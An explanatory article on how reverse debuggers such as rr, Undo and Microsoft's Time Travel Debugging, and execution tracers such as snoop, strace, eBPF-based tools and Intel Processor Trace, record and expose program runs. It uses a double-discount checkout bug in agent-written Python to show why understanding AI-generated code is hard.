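# Reverse debuggers and execution tracing as tools for understanding AI-written code

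## Code that is accepted without being understood, and what can be seen when it runs

A debugger runs another program so that a person can pause it and look at the values inside. Ordinary debuggers only move forwards, but a reverse debugger, also called a time-travel debugger, can also move backwards through a recorded run. A tracer produces a time-ordered list of what a program did, which someone can browse or search afterwards. Programmers built both kinds of tool well before language models could write software, largely to track down faults that are hard to reproduce. Some developers now propose using them to find out what a program does when a language model wrote it and no person has studied it.

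Typically, a developer who wants a feature, such as a checkout discount for an online shop, gives the task to a coding agent. The agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it reports that the task is done. It produces a few hundred lines of code, and the tests pass. The developer skims the change and merges it into the shared code from which the team builds its product. The feature works, but nobody understands how the code produces that result.

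### How much code this concerns

The most recent company figure comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November ahead of a planned stock market listing, reports that Claude accounted for more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). From July to September, the average daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

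Anthropic's earlier *When AI builds itself* put the share at more than 80% as of May 2026, up from low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. That figure covers only lines merged into production. The company's leaders had spoken publicly of 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code, so some of the step from 80 to 90 may reflect a change in what the company counts. The same caution applies to volume, since the earlier account had the typical engineer merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Volume is what matters here, though, because somebody may later have to understand each line.

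Anthropic is an extreme case, and it sells the product in question. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous fall. It also cites a survey by Sonar, a maker of code-checking software, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, no longer considers the percentage a relevant measure, according to Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026).

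Reading code has not sped up as much as writing it, and Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck. One employee recalled days when "everything breaks" for no reason the employee could see, and then realizing, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues calculate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that even non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. Staff have responded by building tools to make the agents' work visible and by monitoring it instead of reading it all.

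### Comprehension debt

Comprehension debt, which many authors call cognitive debt, is the gap between what a developer understands of a program and what they would need to understand to change, check or repair it. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, credits the term to Jason Gorman and contrasts it with technical debt, the older name for shortcuts in a program that make later work harder. Unlike technical debt, which an inspector can find in the code, comprehension debt is in people's heads, so no automated check of the code detects it, and it can grow while the code is good and every test passes. It tends to surface when someone has to make a change. Ahmad studied the project diaries of 207 software engineering students and quotes one whose code had worked well until it needed altering. The student then struggled with even the simplest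 syntax of the language.

Professionals describe something similar. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organizations between February and May 2026. One said that a week's changes used to come to a few hundred lines but now come to 10,000 or 20,000, and "there is really no way to read it." Another explained why teams put off reading the code: "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward." This interviewee added that the person who suffers is whoever later tries to reorganize the code and cannot find a place to begin.

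Lyu and colleagues reserve the term for understanding that a team knowingly postpones. The wider sense seems more useful, since a team that hasn't noticed a gap in its understanding will still have to close it. Their interviewees all build coding agents professionally, most at large technology companies, and probably feel the pressure earlier and more strongly than other developers. The interviews also collected people's accounts of their work and did not measure what anyone understood.

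### Reading the text and watching the run

Source code is the text of a program, written in a programming language. Most of it consists of functions, which are named pieces of code that other pieces can call. A running program holds values in memory, such as the contents of a shopping cart or the price of an order. Its state is all of those values at one moment, and it changes constantly while the source code stays the same.

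Reading source code and observing a run therefore give different kinds of knowledge. The code covers every run the program could have, with every possible input and network failure, but the reader has to work out which runs matter and keep track of changing values in their head while following them. Someone observing a run sees the actual values and order of events without having to infer them, but learns only about that run. A different customer or a slower network might send the program down another path.

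Some questions are much easier to answer by watching the code run. LaToza's lecture slides, *Theories of Program Comprehension in the Age of LLMs*, include questions that developers found hard to answer about their code. They come from research he published with Brad Myers in 2010, long before coding agents. Examples are "What happens if this operation times out?" and "How did this runtime state occur?", the second of which came up twelve times. The longest investigation in the slides, an attempt to find out how a program was altering one data structure, took 83 minutes. Developers who cannot get an answer often guess. LaToza gives the example of one who assumed a function call was redundant, when the program also reached that code in several other situations.

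Reading the source can reveal even less about what a program does when an AI wrote it. A practitioner interviewed by Lyu and colleagues found a thousand lines duplicated elsewhere in the program, next to a function that nothing called. The agent had left the old implementation in place, so a reader had to understand both versions. Watching the program run would at least have shown which version it used.

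Programmers have several common ways to learn what happens when a program runs. A test is a small piece of code that calls the program with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A print statement is a line that a programmer adds to display a value when the program reaches that point. A log is a file of such messages that a program writes during normal operation, usually at points its author thought important. An execution trace, or trace, is a time-ordered list of what the program did in one run. Depending on the chosen level of detail, it may record every function call or every change to every value.

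### A checkout that charges 81

Suppose an agent has written the following checkout code in Python. It should take 10% off the total, charge the customer, and retry if the payment service does not respond in time.

```
 1  def apply_discount(order):
 2      order["total"] = order["total"] * 90 // 100
 3
 4  def checkout(order, gateway):
 5      for attempt in range(3):
 6          apply_discount(order)
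 7          try:
 8              gateway.charge(order["total"])
 9              return order["total"]
10          except TimeoutError:
11              continue
12      raise RuntimeError("payment failed")
13
14  def test_discount():
15      order = {"total": 100}
16      assert checkout(order, WorkingGateway()) == 90
```

The function on lines 1 and 2 replaces the order's total with 90% of it. The checkout function makes up to three attempts, each time applying the discount and then sending a charge request to the payment service, here called the gateway. If the service responds, the function returns the amount and ends. If the request times out, line 11 sends the program back to the top of the loop, and the discount function runs again on an already discounted total.

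For an order of 100, with a first request that never reaches the payment service, the run goes like this:

| Step | Line | Event | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Checkout begins | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | First discount | 90 |
| 3 | 8 | Request to charge 90 times out | 90 |
| 4 | 2 | Second discount | 81 |
| 5 | 8 | Request to charge 81 succeeds | 81 |

The customer pays 81 instead of 90, and a second timeout would lower the price to 72. The table is a small trace made by hand, and a reader can see the fault at step 4.

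The test on lines 14 to 16 correctly passes. Its stand-in for the payment service always answers at once, so the loop runs once and the total is 90. If no other test includes a timeout, the suite never runs lines 10 and 11. A tool that lists untested lines would flag those two, which is a useful hint, but the mistake is on line 6. Even a test with a timeout would miss the fault if it checked only that the payment eventually went through. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees complained more generally that teams judge an agent's work by the existing tests, even where those are incomplete, because they are the tests the teams have.

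The discount function is correct for one call, and retrying after a timeout is ordinary practice, but combining them causes the fault. Moving line 6 above the loop fixes it. A careful reader would probably find the fault in a minute or two, because the whole program fits on a screen. In a real shop's code, the discount and the retry might be in separate files, inside one of those 10,000-line changes that nobody read.

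### What an ordinary debugger offers

Some weeks later the shop's accountant notices a few orders charged at 81. The log records the amount of each successful payment, so it confirms the wrong price but doesn't show the cause. A developer who did not write the checkout and has never read it closely opens a debugger.

The basic tool is the breakpoint, which pauses the program when it reaches a given line. The developer sets one on line 8, just before the charge, and places a test order for 100. When the program pauses, the debugger shows a total of 90, which is correct. The developer tries again and gets the same result, because the payment service is responding quickly today.

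If a request times out on the tenth try, the program pauses at line 8 for the second time in one order, and the total is now 81. The debugger also displays the call stack, which lists the functions that have started but not finished. The stack contains the checkout function and whatever called it, but not the discount function, which has run twice and finished both times. The program has also overwritten the earlier values, 100 and 90. The attempt counter is at 1 instead of 0, which shows that this is a second pass, but this helps only someone who already suspects the retry.

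An ordinary debugger shows the program's current state in detail, but the cause of the wrong price lies in the past. The developer must restart the program with a breakpoint on line 2 and wait for another timeout. A watchpoint, which pauses the program whenever a given piece of memory changes, would catch both discounts, but only if the developer had set it before they were applied. Print statements must also be added beforehand. Pausing can also change the program's behavior, because the payment service keeps running and a waiting connection may time out just because of the pause.

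A developer who suspects timeouts does not have to wait for one. They can write a stand-in for the payment service that fails on the first request and succeeds on the second, then repeat the fault at will. An ordinary debugger or two print statements are then enough to investigate it. Knowing what to suspect in the first place is harder. Someone who wrote the program usually has some idea of which values change and where, and can place a breakpoint well on the second or third guess. Someone who accepted the code from an agent starts without that knowledge, but needs it to choose where to stop the program in an ordinary debugger.

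LaToza distinguishes defects that are visible in the source code from those that can be diagnosed only with information about the execution. A reader could find the checkout's fault in the code, and anyone who could see the whole run would spot it immediately. The shop's developer had a test that never reached the fault, a log that recorded only the final amount, and a debugger that showed only the program's current state. How could someone who did not write this code observe it well enough to find out what it does?

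## How a reverse debugger records a run and steps backwards

The shop's developer could see a total of 81, but not the values that the program had overwritten. A debugger could keep those values by saving every change the program makes to its memory. Undo, a company that sells a reverse debugger, says early tools did this but were too slow and used too much storage for all but the smallest programs. Modern tools save much less and recompute the rest.

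### Saving only what came from outside

A processor executes simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or copying a value from memory. With few exceptions, it is deterministic, meaning the same instructions give the same results whenever they start from the same state. If the checkout starts with an order of 100, the processor will compute a discounted total of 90 every time, so a recorder doesn't need to store the 90.

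The timeout, however, depended on the network that day. It is nondeterministic input, which is anything that can differ between two runs of the same program, such as the clock, network data or the order in which threads run. Record and replay means saving every such input to a file, called the recording, so that the run can be repeated exactly. For the faulty order, the recording would contain the order as it arrived, the timeout and the later success, along with many details that nobody would look at. It could leave out both discounts, because the replayed program would calculate them again.

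A recorder that misses even one input may produce a useless recording. If the recorder missed the timeout, the replayed program would take a different path after line 8, and the remaining saved inputs would no longer match what it was doing. *To Catch a Failure*, by O'Callahan, Huey and colleagues, calls the method "all or nothing" for this reason.

### How rr records a program

rr is a free debugger for Linux. Robert O'Callahan and others at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, built it to catch test failures that appeared only occasionally. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, explain how it records ordinary programs without any change to the program, the operating system or the hardware.

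Most outside information reaches a program through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, devices and network connections. To send a charge request, for example, the checkout makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Linux notifies rr when the call begins and when it ends, and rr saves the result, including any memory the kernel changed. To do this, rr needs a description of what each system call can change. Its developers write these descriptions by hand and have to extend them when applications use unfamiliar calls.

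During replay, rr lets the program run until it reaches the same system call, then skips the call and puts the saved result into memory. The replay opens no files and sends no messages, so a developer can replay the checkout as many times as needed without charging the customer again.

Linux lets programs avoid the delay of a system call by reading the clock from memory that the kernel keeps up to date. rr disables this shortcut so that these readings become system calls it can record. A program can also read a counter inside the processor directly, so rr makes the processor stop at that instruction and saves the value.

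Programs with multiple threads are harder to record. A thread is a sequence of instructions that can run alongside others in the same program while sharing their memory. Modern processors have several cores, each able to run a thread, so two threads can change the same value at almost the same moment. The outcome can then depend on which change happens first, and that may vary from run to run. Recording every access to shared memory would be slow, so rr runs one thread at a time and records when it switches between them.

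To replay those switches, rr must interrupt a thread at exactly the right instruction. It must do the same for signals, which are notifications from the operating system that can interrupt a program almost anywhere. rr measures the program's progress with a hardware performance counter, a part of the processor that counts events such as completed instructions. It can't use clock time because a replay does not run at the original speed.

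Most of these counters are slightly inaccurate. For example, a processor may count an instruction twice if it has to restart it. Such errors hardly matter when measuring performance, but they would make a replay diverge from the recorded run. O'Callahan and colleagues found only one reliable counter on modern Intel processors. It counts conditional branches, which are instructions that send the program one way or another depending on a test, such as whether to repeat a loop.

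Several instructions can run between two branches, so the branch count alone does not identify a point in the run. rr therefore also saves the registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor. One of them holds the address of the current instruction. The processor also interrupts the program dozens of instructions late, so during replay rr schedules the interruption early, sets a breakpoint at the target instruction, and runs to it repeatedly until the count and registers match the saved values.

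The first version of this method was slow because each system call required four switches between the program and the kernel or rr. Copying 15,200 files took 24.5 times as long as normal. The developers then had rr insert a small library into the program to handle common system calls and save their results without stopping the program. That cut the time to 3.7 times normal. Letting the recording share file data with the original files instead of copying it cut the time further, to 1.5 times normal.

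### Slowdowns and recording sizes

O'Callahan and colleagues measured the finished system on a laptop with a four-core Intel processor. The times below are multiples of the time each task takes without rr. The sizes were measured after compression and exclude file data shared with the original files.

| Task | Recording time | Replay time | Recording size per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying 15,200 files | 1.49 | 0.72 | 19.0 MB |
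| Building a program with eight parallel jobs | 7.85 | 11.93 | 15.8 MB |
| JavaScript benchmark | 1.79 | 1.56 | 0.08 MB |
| Firefox tests of web forms | 1.49 | 1.01 | 0.79 MB |
| Network test of the Samba file server | 1.57 | 1.23 | 6.85 MB |

Every task except the build took less than twice as long when recorded. The build normally uses several cores at once, and confining it to one core made it 3.36 times slower even without rr. It also starts more than 2,400 processes, most of them too short-lived for rr's faster way of handling system calls to have much effect.

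The Firefox tests took about 24 seconds without rr, so their recording came to roughly 19 MB. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019), which proposes a narrower recorder for the browser engine Servo, describes rr's logs as "quite large." O'Callahan and colleagues say storage has not been a concern in practice. Both descriptions seem fair, because the data rate varied more than 200-fold across the five tasks. The tasks were also short. A week-long recording of a server at the Samba test's rate would take up about 4 terabytes.

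Some of the limits reported in 2017 no longer apply. The paper said rr could not work on ARM processors, which power phones, Apple's newer computers and many cloud servers. The instructions that ARM programs used to coordinate threads could fail and repeat unpredictably, which made the count of branches unreliable. Newer ARM processors offer instructions without this problem, and the rr project now describes its ARM support as "production quality" for programs that use only those instructions. The project's current list of requirements also includes certain AMD processors.

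Cloud computing was an even bigger obstacle because customers usually rent virtual machines, simulated computers running on shared hardware, and in 2017 most providers did not give them access to performance counters. rr still needs that access, and some virtual machines now provide it. sidkshatriya, in *[ANN] A tool to reverse debug OCaml/other binary runs*, announced a variant of rr that does the counting in software. It works in cloud machines and containers without the counters, but more slowly.

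*rr 5.0 Released* (O'Callahan, 2017) announced a command that packs a recording so that a developer can replay it on another machine, if that machine's processor supports a feature for imitating the original one. A colleague can then investigate a failure without reproducing it.

### Going backwards by running forwards

A processor can't run instructions in reverse, because many of them destroy information. Line 2 of the checkout multiplies the total by 90, divides by 100 and drops the remainder. Totals of 90 and 91 both become 81, so a result of 81 could have come from either.

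To go back one step, a reverse debugger returns to an earlier state and replays the program to the step before the current one. Replaying from the beginning each time would be slow, so the debugger starts from checkpoints, which are saved copies of the program's state. rr typically creates a checkpoint in less than ten milliseconds because the copy and the original share memory until one of them changes it.

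More often, a developer wants to find the last time something happened, such as the last change to a value, and the debugger has to search for it. *Two Reverse-Execution Optimizations* (O'Callahan, 2015) describes the basic procedure in rr. The debugger restores an earlier checkpoint and runs forwards to the present, noting each time the program hits a breakpoint or watchpoint. It then restores a checkpoint again and runs forwards to the last hit.

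Suppose a run has checkpoints every 5 seconds. The developer is at second 60, and the value last changed at second 48. Searching one interval at a time, the debugger does the following:

| Checkpoint restored | Part replayed | Result | Replay needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second 55 | 55–60 | No change | 5 seconds |
| Second 50 | 50–55 | No change | 5 seconds |
| Second 45 | 45–50 | Change at 48 | 5 seconds |
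| Second 45 | 45–48 | Debugger stops at the change | 3 seconds |

The replay takes 18 seconds in total. In the third pass, the debugger has to continue past second 48 because the value might change again before second 50. Only then can it go back and stop at 48. With only one checkpoint, at the start of the run, the same search would take 60 seconds to find the change and 48 to return to it, or 108 in all.

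If *T* is the present, *E* the time of the event and *C* the last checkpoint before it, the debugger must replay (*T* − *C*) + (*E* − *C*) of execution, which here is 15 + 3 = 18 seconds. More frequent checkpoints reduce the time between the checkpoint and the event, but the debugger must still search the 12 seconds between the event and the present. The wait can be shorter than the total replayed, since replay skips periods when the program was idle.

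Checkpoints also take time and storage. *Debugging operating systems with time-traveling virtual machines* (King, Dunlap and Chen) reports tests on whole operating systems. Taking a checkpoint every 25 seconds added less than 4% to the running time and 2–6 MB of data per second, while taking one every 10 seconds added 15–27% to the running time. The system gradually deleted older checkpoints and kept more of those near the present, where a programmer was likely to look. Undo's *System requirements* describes a simpler arrangement, with about 30 checkpoints spread across the run. If they are evenly spaced, they are 2 seconds apart in a one-minute run but 20 minutes apart in a ten-hour run, so going backwards gets slower as the run gets longer.

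Searches can also become slow when the program hits a breakpoint hundreds or thousands of times. O'Callahan describes two remedies in rr. If the developer has attached a condition to the breakpoint, such as stopping only when the total is below 90, rr can usually check it during replay without returning control to the debugger at every hit. If there are still too many hits, rr runs through roughly half of the remaining interval with breakpoints off, then turns them back on to look for the last hit.

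### Finding the second discount

Suppose the shop's developer has a recording of the faulty order and a reverse debugger that displays Python variables. The recording ends with the program printing 81. The developer sets a watchpoint on the total and runs the recording backwards.

The debugger stops at line 2, where the total changed from 90 to 81. The call stack now includes the discount function and shows that line 6 called it. The attempt counter is 1, so this was the second attempt.

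The developer runs the program backwards again. It passes the timeout in reverse and stops at line 2 again, at the point where the total changed from 100 to 90 and the attempt counter is 0. The program has discounted one order twice, and stepping forwards from here would show the timeout that made the loop repeat.

The developer started with only a wrong number and used a watchpoint to find where it was written. The developer can repeat the investigation as often as necessary, because every replay has the same values and memory locations.

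The rr project demonstrates the same method on Firefox, which has millions of lines of code. A developer finds that an object on a page has an incorrect width of 12,000. With two commands, the developer sets a watchpoint on the width and runs the program backwards to the line that changed it from 11,220 to 12,000.

A reverse debugger can help trace a fault to its cause only if someone was recording when the fault occurred and noticed that a value was wrong. The debugger can show that the program applied two discounts, but not that the shop wanted only one.

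The Python interpreter that runs the checkout code is a Linux program, so rr could record the checkout. But the debugger would show the interpreter's internal memory instead of the order's total. O'Callahan (2024), in *Advanced Debugging Technology In Practice*, lists debugging at the level of languages like Python among the problems that still need better solutions.

### rr, Undo, Microsoft and recorders for browsers

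The main recorders observe programs in different ways, which largely determines where each one works. The table shows their status in late 2026.

| | rr | Undo | Microsoft Time Travel Debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Runs the original code and uses processor counters | Translates the code as it runs | Emulates the processor's instructions |
| Operating system | Linux | Linux | Windows |
| Processors | Intel, certain AMD and ARM | Intel and AMD, with ARM on request | Intel, AMD and ARM |
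| Languages | Compiled languages such as C, C++, Go and Rust | The same, plus Java and Kotlin | Compiled Windows programs |
| Recording time, as a multiple of normal | About 1.2 at best | About 1.4 at best | Typically 10–20 |
| Can start partway through a run | No | Yes | Yes |

Undo's software reads each piece of code just before it runs and produces an equivalent version that also counts instructions and records outside inputs. It doesn't need hardware counters, so it works on most cloud machines. It keeps the recording in memory and can discard the oldest part as memory fills up, which suits programs that run for a long time before failing. The best-case slowdowns in the table come from Undo's own comparison with rr, and the company says either tool may be faster on a real program.

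That comparison also says rr cannot replay a recording on a different model of processor, although O'Callahan announced support for this in 2017. The comparison is more useful for understanding the two designs than for judging which is better, since Undo competes with rr.

Microsoft's Time Travel Debugging (TTD), which grew out of a research system called iDNA, observes the program in more detail. O'Callahan and colleagues explain that iDNA monitors every instruction that reads from memory, so it can record threads running in parallel. This monitoring slows the program. Microsoft's *Time Travel Debugging overview* says a recorded run typically takes about 10 to 20 times as long, and forrestthewoods, in *WinDbg Time Travelling Debugger is Amazing Magic*, reports that the files grow by around a gigabyte per second. In a program like the checkout, that slowdown could itself cause requests to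 time out.

eShard, which sells a rival product, points out that TTD can't record the Windows kernel and covers only one process at a time. A process is a running program with its own memory, and large applications often consist of several. If a helper process caused the fault, the developer would see only its effects on the process in the recording. rr, by contrast, automatically follows every process that the original program starts.

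Web pages are difficult to record for a different reason. The browser loads images, plays animations and updates the screen while their JavaScript code runs. *McFly* (Vilk, Berger and colleagues, 2018) presents a reverse debugger for Microsoft's Edge browser that keeps the code and the screen synchronized. For an animation, for example, it saves the number of the current frame instead of every pixel. It makes a checkpoint every two seconds by default and logs network responses, user actions and other events in between. Microsoft put core parts of this work into one of its products.

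Replay, a commercial service for web developers, works at a lower level. Its modified browser records what passes between the browser and the operating system. Replay can then run the same browser again from the recording while the developer examines the page's JavaScript. The developer has to make the fault happen in that browser, and the recording does not include code running on the website's server.

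### Programs that are hard to record

Programs that keep many cores busy are still the hardest to record. rr and Undo both run a program's threads one at a time, so faults that occur only when two cores access memory simultaneously disappear, and some others become rare. O'Callahan, Huey and colleagues report that Mozilla sometimes ran a test as many as 100,000 times under rr without reproducing a known failure. They then added a "chaos mode" that switches between threads at random, which has helped developers reproduce many faults but increases the slowdown. O'Callahan doubted that anyone knew how to record highly parallel programs with low overhead on existing hardware when their threads compete for the same memory.

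Memory shared with a program outside the recording raises a similar problem, because that program may change a value at any time without a system call or other notice to the recorder. rr avoids the problem by turning off common uses of shared memory, and it doesn't support the rest. Undo can record what the recorded program reads from such memory. Undo's *Reverse debugging concurrency issues using multi-process correlation* describes how the tool also logs the order in which several processes use shared memory, so that a developer can move between their separate recordings.

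Graphics processors can also write directly to a program's memory. rr prevents programs from using them directly, and though many programs still work without that access, some don't. Undo warns that a program that uses a graphics processor may crash or behave differently, and that its recording may not replay correctly. These limits rule out recording much machine-learning software, which does most of its calculation on graphics processors.

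A recording also normally covers only one machine. The shop's recording would include the payment service's replies, but a developer could not step backwards into the service to see why the first request timed out. That would require a recording from the other company's computer and some way to match the two recordings. Even within one company, a large application may run across dozens of machines, and these tools would record each one separately.

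### Why few developers used them

Recorders for ordinary Linux programs date back to at least 1999. King and colleagues published their reverse debugger for whole operating systems in 2005, the same year Greg Law and Julian Smith founded Undo. VMware, which makes virtual machines, added record and replay to one of its main products and later dropped it. In 2015, O'Callahan announced the first stable version of rr that could run backwards (*rr 4.0 Released With Reverse Execution*). Microsoft released TTD to the public in 2017 (*Time Travel Debugging now available WinDbg Preview*).

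Such tools had a clear use. Vilk and colleagues cite interviews in which developers said they stepped too far forwards "all of the time" and had to start again. Yet most programmers kept relying on print statements and ordinary debuggers.

O'Callahan gave several explanations in a 2024 account based on a talk to debugging researchers. Many developers had heard of reverse debuggers but did not believe they worked on real programs. They also expected debuggers to be free, which made commercial ones hard to sell. O'Callahan had this problem with Pernosco, a paid service he co-founded that indexes an entire rr recording so developers can search it. Customers liked it and kept subscribing, but some people were content with rr, which is free.

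He thinks a more basic problem is that developers treat these debuggers as a last resort. A developer who finds a bug usually adds a print statement and runs the program again. They turn to a recorder only after that has failed several times, and then they may have to install it, learn its commands and reproduce the bug. Because people rarely use these tools, companies invest little in them, and the tools remain less convenient than they could be.

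Technical limits also slowed adoption. In 2017, O'Callahan and colleagues thought the main obstacle for rr was probably the lack of performance counters in the cloud. But O'Callahan attributes rr's recent growth to word of mouth, since it had gained no major feature in eight years. These are his impressions, and he built the tools, sells one of them, and gives no figures for how many developers use them.

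He does say that they have caught on among browser makers, security researchers, financial firms, large technology companies and the teams that build programming languages. He says these users all have "lots of code they don't understand." Coding agents are now putting many more developers in that position, but not all of them will be able to use the same tools. The checkout runs in Python, and a real shop would probably run it on rented cloud machines alongside several other services, whereas rr works best with C and C++ programs on a single Linux computer.

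O'Callahan would like every test run to produce a recording automatically, so that opening a powerful debugger is quicker than adding a print statement. He expects this to take a lot of work but thinks it is feasible for at least some kinds of software.

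## How a full trace of a run is made, searched and shown

A reverse debugger can reach any moment of a recorded run, but it shows only one at a time, and the developer has to decide where to go. The shop's developer could start from the wrong total, but someone who has just accepted an agent's code and seen nothing go wrong has no such starting point. A tracer shows the whole run, so a person can look through it without first choosing a line or a value.

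### Showing each line as it ran

Chiplunkar and Pit-Claudel (2026), in *Tracers for debugging and program exploration*, describe debugging as a cycle of forming hypotheses about a program and testing them. Breakpoints and print statements are good for testing and can confirm, for example, that a function received the wrong value. But if a program seems to run forever, the cause might be an endless loop, an unanswered request or just a very long calculation. The developer has to pick one of these, and a place in the code to look, before a breakpoint helps. A programmer exploring unfamiliar code, which may have no fault, also has to decide what to look for and where.

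Ko and Myers found in earlier research that almost 90% of developers' first guesses about a cause were wrong, as they report in *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* (2010).

Chiplunkar and Pit-Claudel acknowledge that stepping through a program or logging its progress can suggest hypotheses, but both take effort. Stepping into a function replaces the code on the screen with other code, often from another file. Logging requires someone to write the messages, which takes more work as the program grows. The call stack lists all the unfinished calls of a recursive function, but it doesn't show earlier iterations of a loop, such as the checkout's first attempt.

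They propose recording every statement that a program executes, along with its values, and showing the statements in the order they ran instead of the order in which they appear in the file. To go back in time, the developer scrolls up. For the faulty order, a trace in this style would look roughly like this:

```
Step  Line
  1     4   checkout(order = {"total": 100})
  2     5     attempt = 0
  3     6     apply_discount(order)
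  4     2       order["total"] = 100 * 90 // 100  ->  90
  5     7     try
  6     8     gateway.charge(90)  ->  TimeoutError
  7    10     except TimeoutError
  8    11     continue
  9     5     attempt = 1
 10     6     apply_discount(order)
 11     2       order["total"] = 90 * 90 // 100  ->  81
 12     7     try
 13     8     gateway.charge(81)  ->  succeeds
 14     9     return 81
```

Line 2 appears once in the source file but twice in this listing because it ran twice. A reader who had never thought about retries could still notice that the second discount starts from 90. The listing omits the lines run inside the gateway's charge function, which might include thousands of lines of library code.

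The proposed tracer is still a mock-up, although student projects have recorded traces of Java programs for it. Python programmers can already get a similar trace from snoop, a free tool that prints it as plain text with variable values.

### Adding recording code to the program

One way to make such a trace is instrumentation, which means inserting extra code that records what the program does. For the discount, it might look like this:

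```
order["total"] = order["total"] * 90 // 100
record(line=2, name="total", value=order["total"])
```

A tool inserts these extra lines automatically, usually in a copy of the code that the developer never sees. Ko and Myers considered three ways to record a Java program's run. Changing the source code would work on any computer, but it would be the slowest method and miss libraries that come only in compiled form. Changing the virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs, would probably be faster but would tie the tool to one version of that software. They chose to change the bytecode, the intermediate form of a Java program, as each part loads. Python has a built-in hook for tracing, which snoop uses.

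Recording a step can take far longer than the step itself. *Debugging Backwards in Time* (Lewis, 2003) reports slowdowns for an early Java tool that recorded every assignment and function call. A loop that added up a small list of numbers ran 300 times slower, because each addition needed only a few processor cycles. A loop that built short pieces of text ran 2 times slower, because most of its work happened in library code that the tool did not record. Among whole programs, the slowdown ranged from 7 times for a software build tool to 300 times for part of the debugger itself. Ko and Myers' later tool slowed interactive programs by a factor of 2 to 8, and programs such as compilers by a factor of 10 to 20.

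Skipping the libraries saves time but leaves gaps in the trace. If a program stores a value through a library function and reads it back later, the trace may not show where the value came from. *LLM as an Execution Estimator* (Pei, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to infer the missing steps from the code and the partial trace. On three sets of test problems, the tool found the step that had set a value with 80.3%, 91.1% and 98.3% accuracy, compared with 39.0%, 82.0% and 59.9% for the best earlier tools. About one answer in five was still wrong on the first set, and a trace that includes guesses is weaker evidence of what a program did.

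### Watching from the kernel

A tracer can also observe a program from outside, without changing it. By watching system calls in the kernel, it can list the files the program opens, the messages it sends and the other programs it starts.

The traditional Linux tool for this is strace, which stops the program at each system call so that a separate process can inspect it. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) attributes this method's slowness to frequent switching between the program and the monitor, the same problem that slowed the first version of rr. In a worst-case test in Gregg's *strace wow much syscall* (2014), a command that made system calls as fast as possible took 46 seconds under strace instead of about a tenth of a second, or 442 times as long.

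Newer tracers use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs safely inside the kernel, so recording needs far less switching. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) used it to follow the coding agent Claude Code and every process it started. Tracing increased the running time by an average of 2.9% over three tasks. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured an increase of 1.7% to 4.5% with the same tracer, and of as much as 8% with their own tracer, which also tracks how files and connections pass information between processes. These percentages are low partly because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the language model to reply, and a program that constantly makes system calls would slow down more.

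For the faulty order, a kernel trace would show two exchanges with the payment service and the wait between them. It would not show the discounts, since the program calculates them in its own memory without a system call. If the program encrypted its messages, the trace would not show the amounts either. AgentSight also reads messages inside the encryption library, before the library encrypts them. A tracer that did this for the shop could show the program sending 90 and then 81, but not why the amount changed.

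### A log of branches from the processor

Intel Processor Trace, a feature of many Intel processors, records a program's path, mainly by logging which way the program went at each branch. Facebook, now Meta, built a debugging system on this feature in 2021 for crashes that engineers could not reproduce and that might affect only 0.1% of its servers. The company's *Reverse debugging at scale* explains how the system works.

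Each server continuously logs all its running processes into a circular buffer, an area of memory in which new data overwrites the oldest. Large servers can produce hundreds of megabytes of this data per second, so after a crash, new data would soon overwrite the useful part of the log. A small eBPF program therefore alerts the collector within a few milliseconds of the crash. The collector copies the crashed process's log and stores it with the compiled code of the program that crashed.

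Later, on another machine, a debugger reconstructs the sequence of instructions that the processor executed by following the compiled code and using the log to see which way each branch went. The debugger then works out which function called which, so an engineer can step backwards over a call without stepping through the millions of instructions inside it. The log also includes precise times, which an engineer can use to find out why one request took longer than another.

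A branch log does not record values. If the checkout were a compiled program, the log would show that the loop repeated and that the discount function ran twice, but not the values 100, 90 and 81. An engineer who suspected the discount could confirm the second call, but could not use the log to trace a wrong price to its source. Facebook's system also saves a log only when a process crashes, so it would not have saved one for the checkout, which finished normally.

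### An index of every change

A trace in time order makes it easy to see what happened next, but harder to find the last change to a value, which may be a million lines earlier. An omniscient debugger lets the user query any moment of a recorded run, usually through an index of all state changes.

*Bringing Back-in-Time Debugging Down to the Database* (2017) traces the idea to EXDAMS, a debugger of the late 1960s that stored a program's earlier states on tape. Lewis introduced the term "omniscient debugging" in 2003 and argued that designers should have asked what would help the programmer most, instead of what a debugger could show while a program was running. Lewis thought programmers most often ask, "Who set this variable?"

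Lewis's debugger gives every event a number and keeps a list of values for each variable. For the order's total, the list would be:

| Step | New total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 4 | 90 |
| 11 | 81 |

To find the total at step 8, the debugger takes the latest entry up to that point, which is 90 from step 4. To find what last changed the total before the checkout returned at step 14, it takes the entry for step 11. Neither answer requires running the program again, whereas the reverse debugger in the earlier 60-second example had to replay 18 seconds of the run to answer the same kind of question. Long lists are also quick to search. Because the entries are in time order, each comparison can rule out half of those remaining, so finding one change among a million takes about 20 comparisons.

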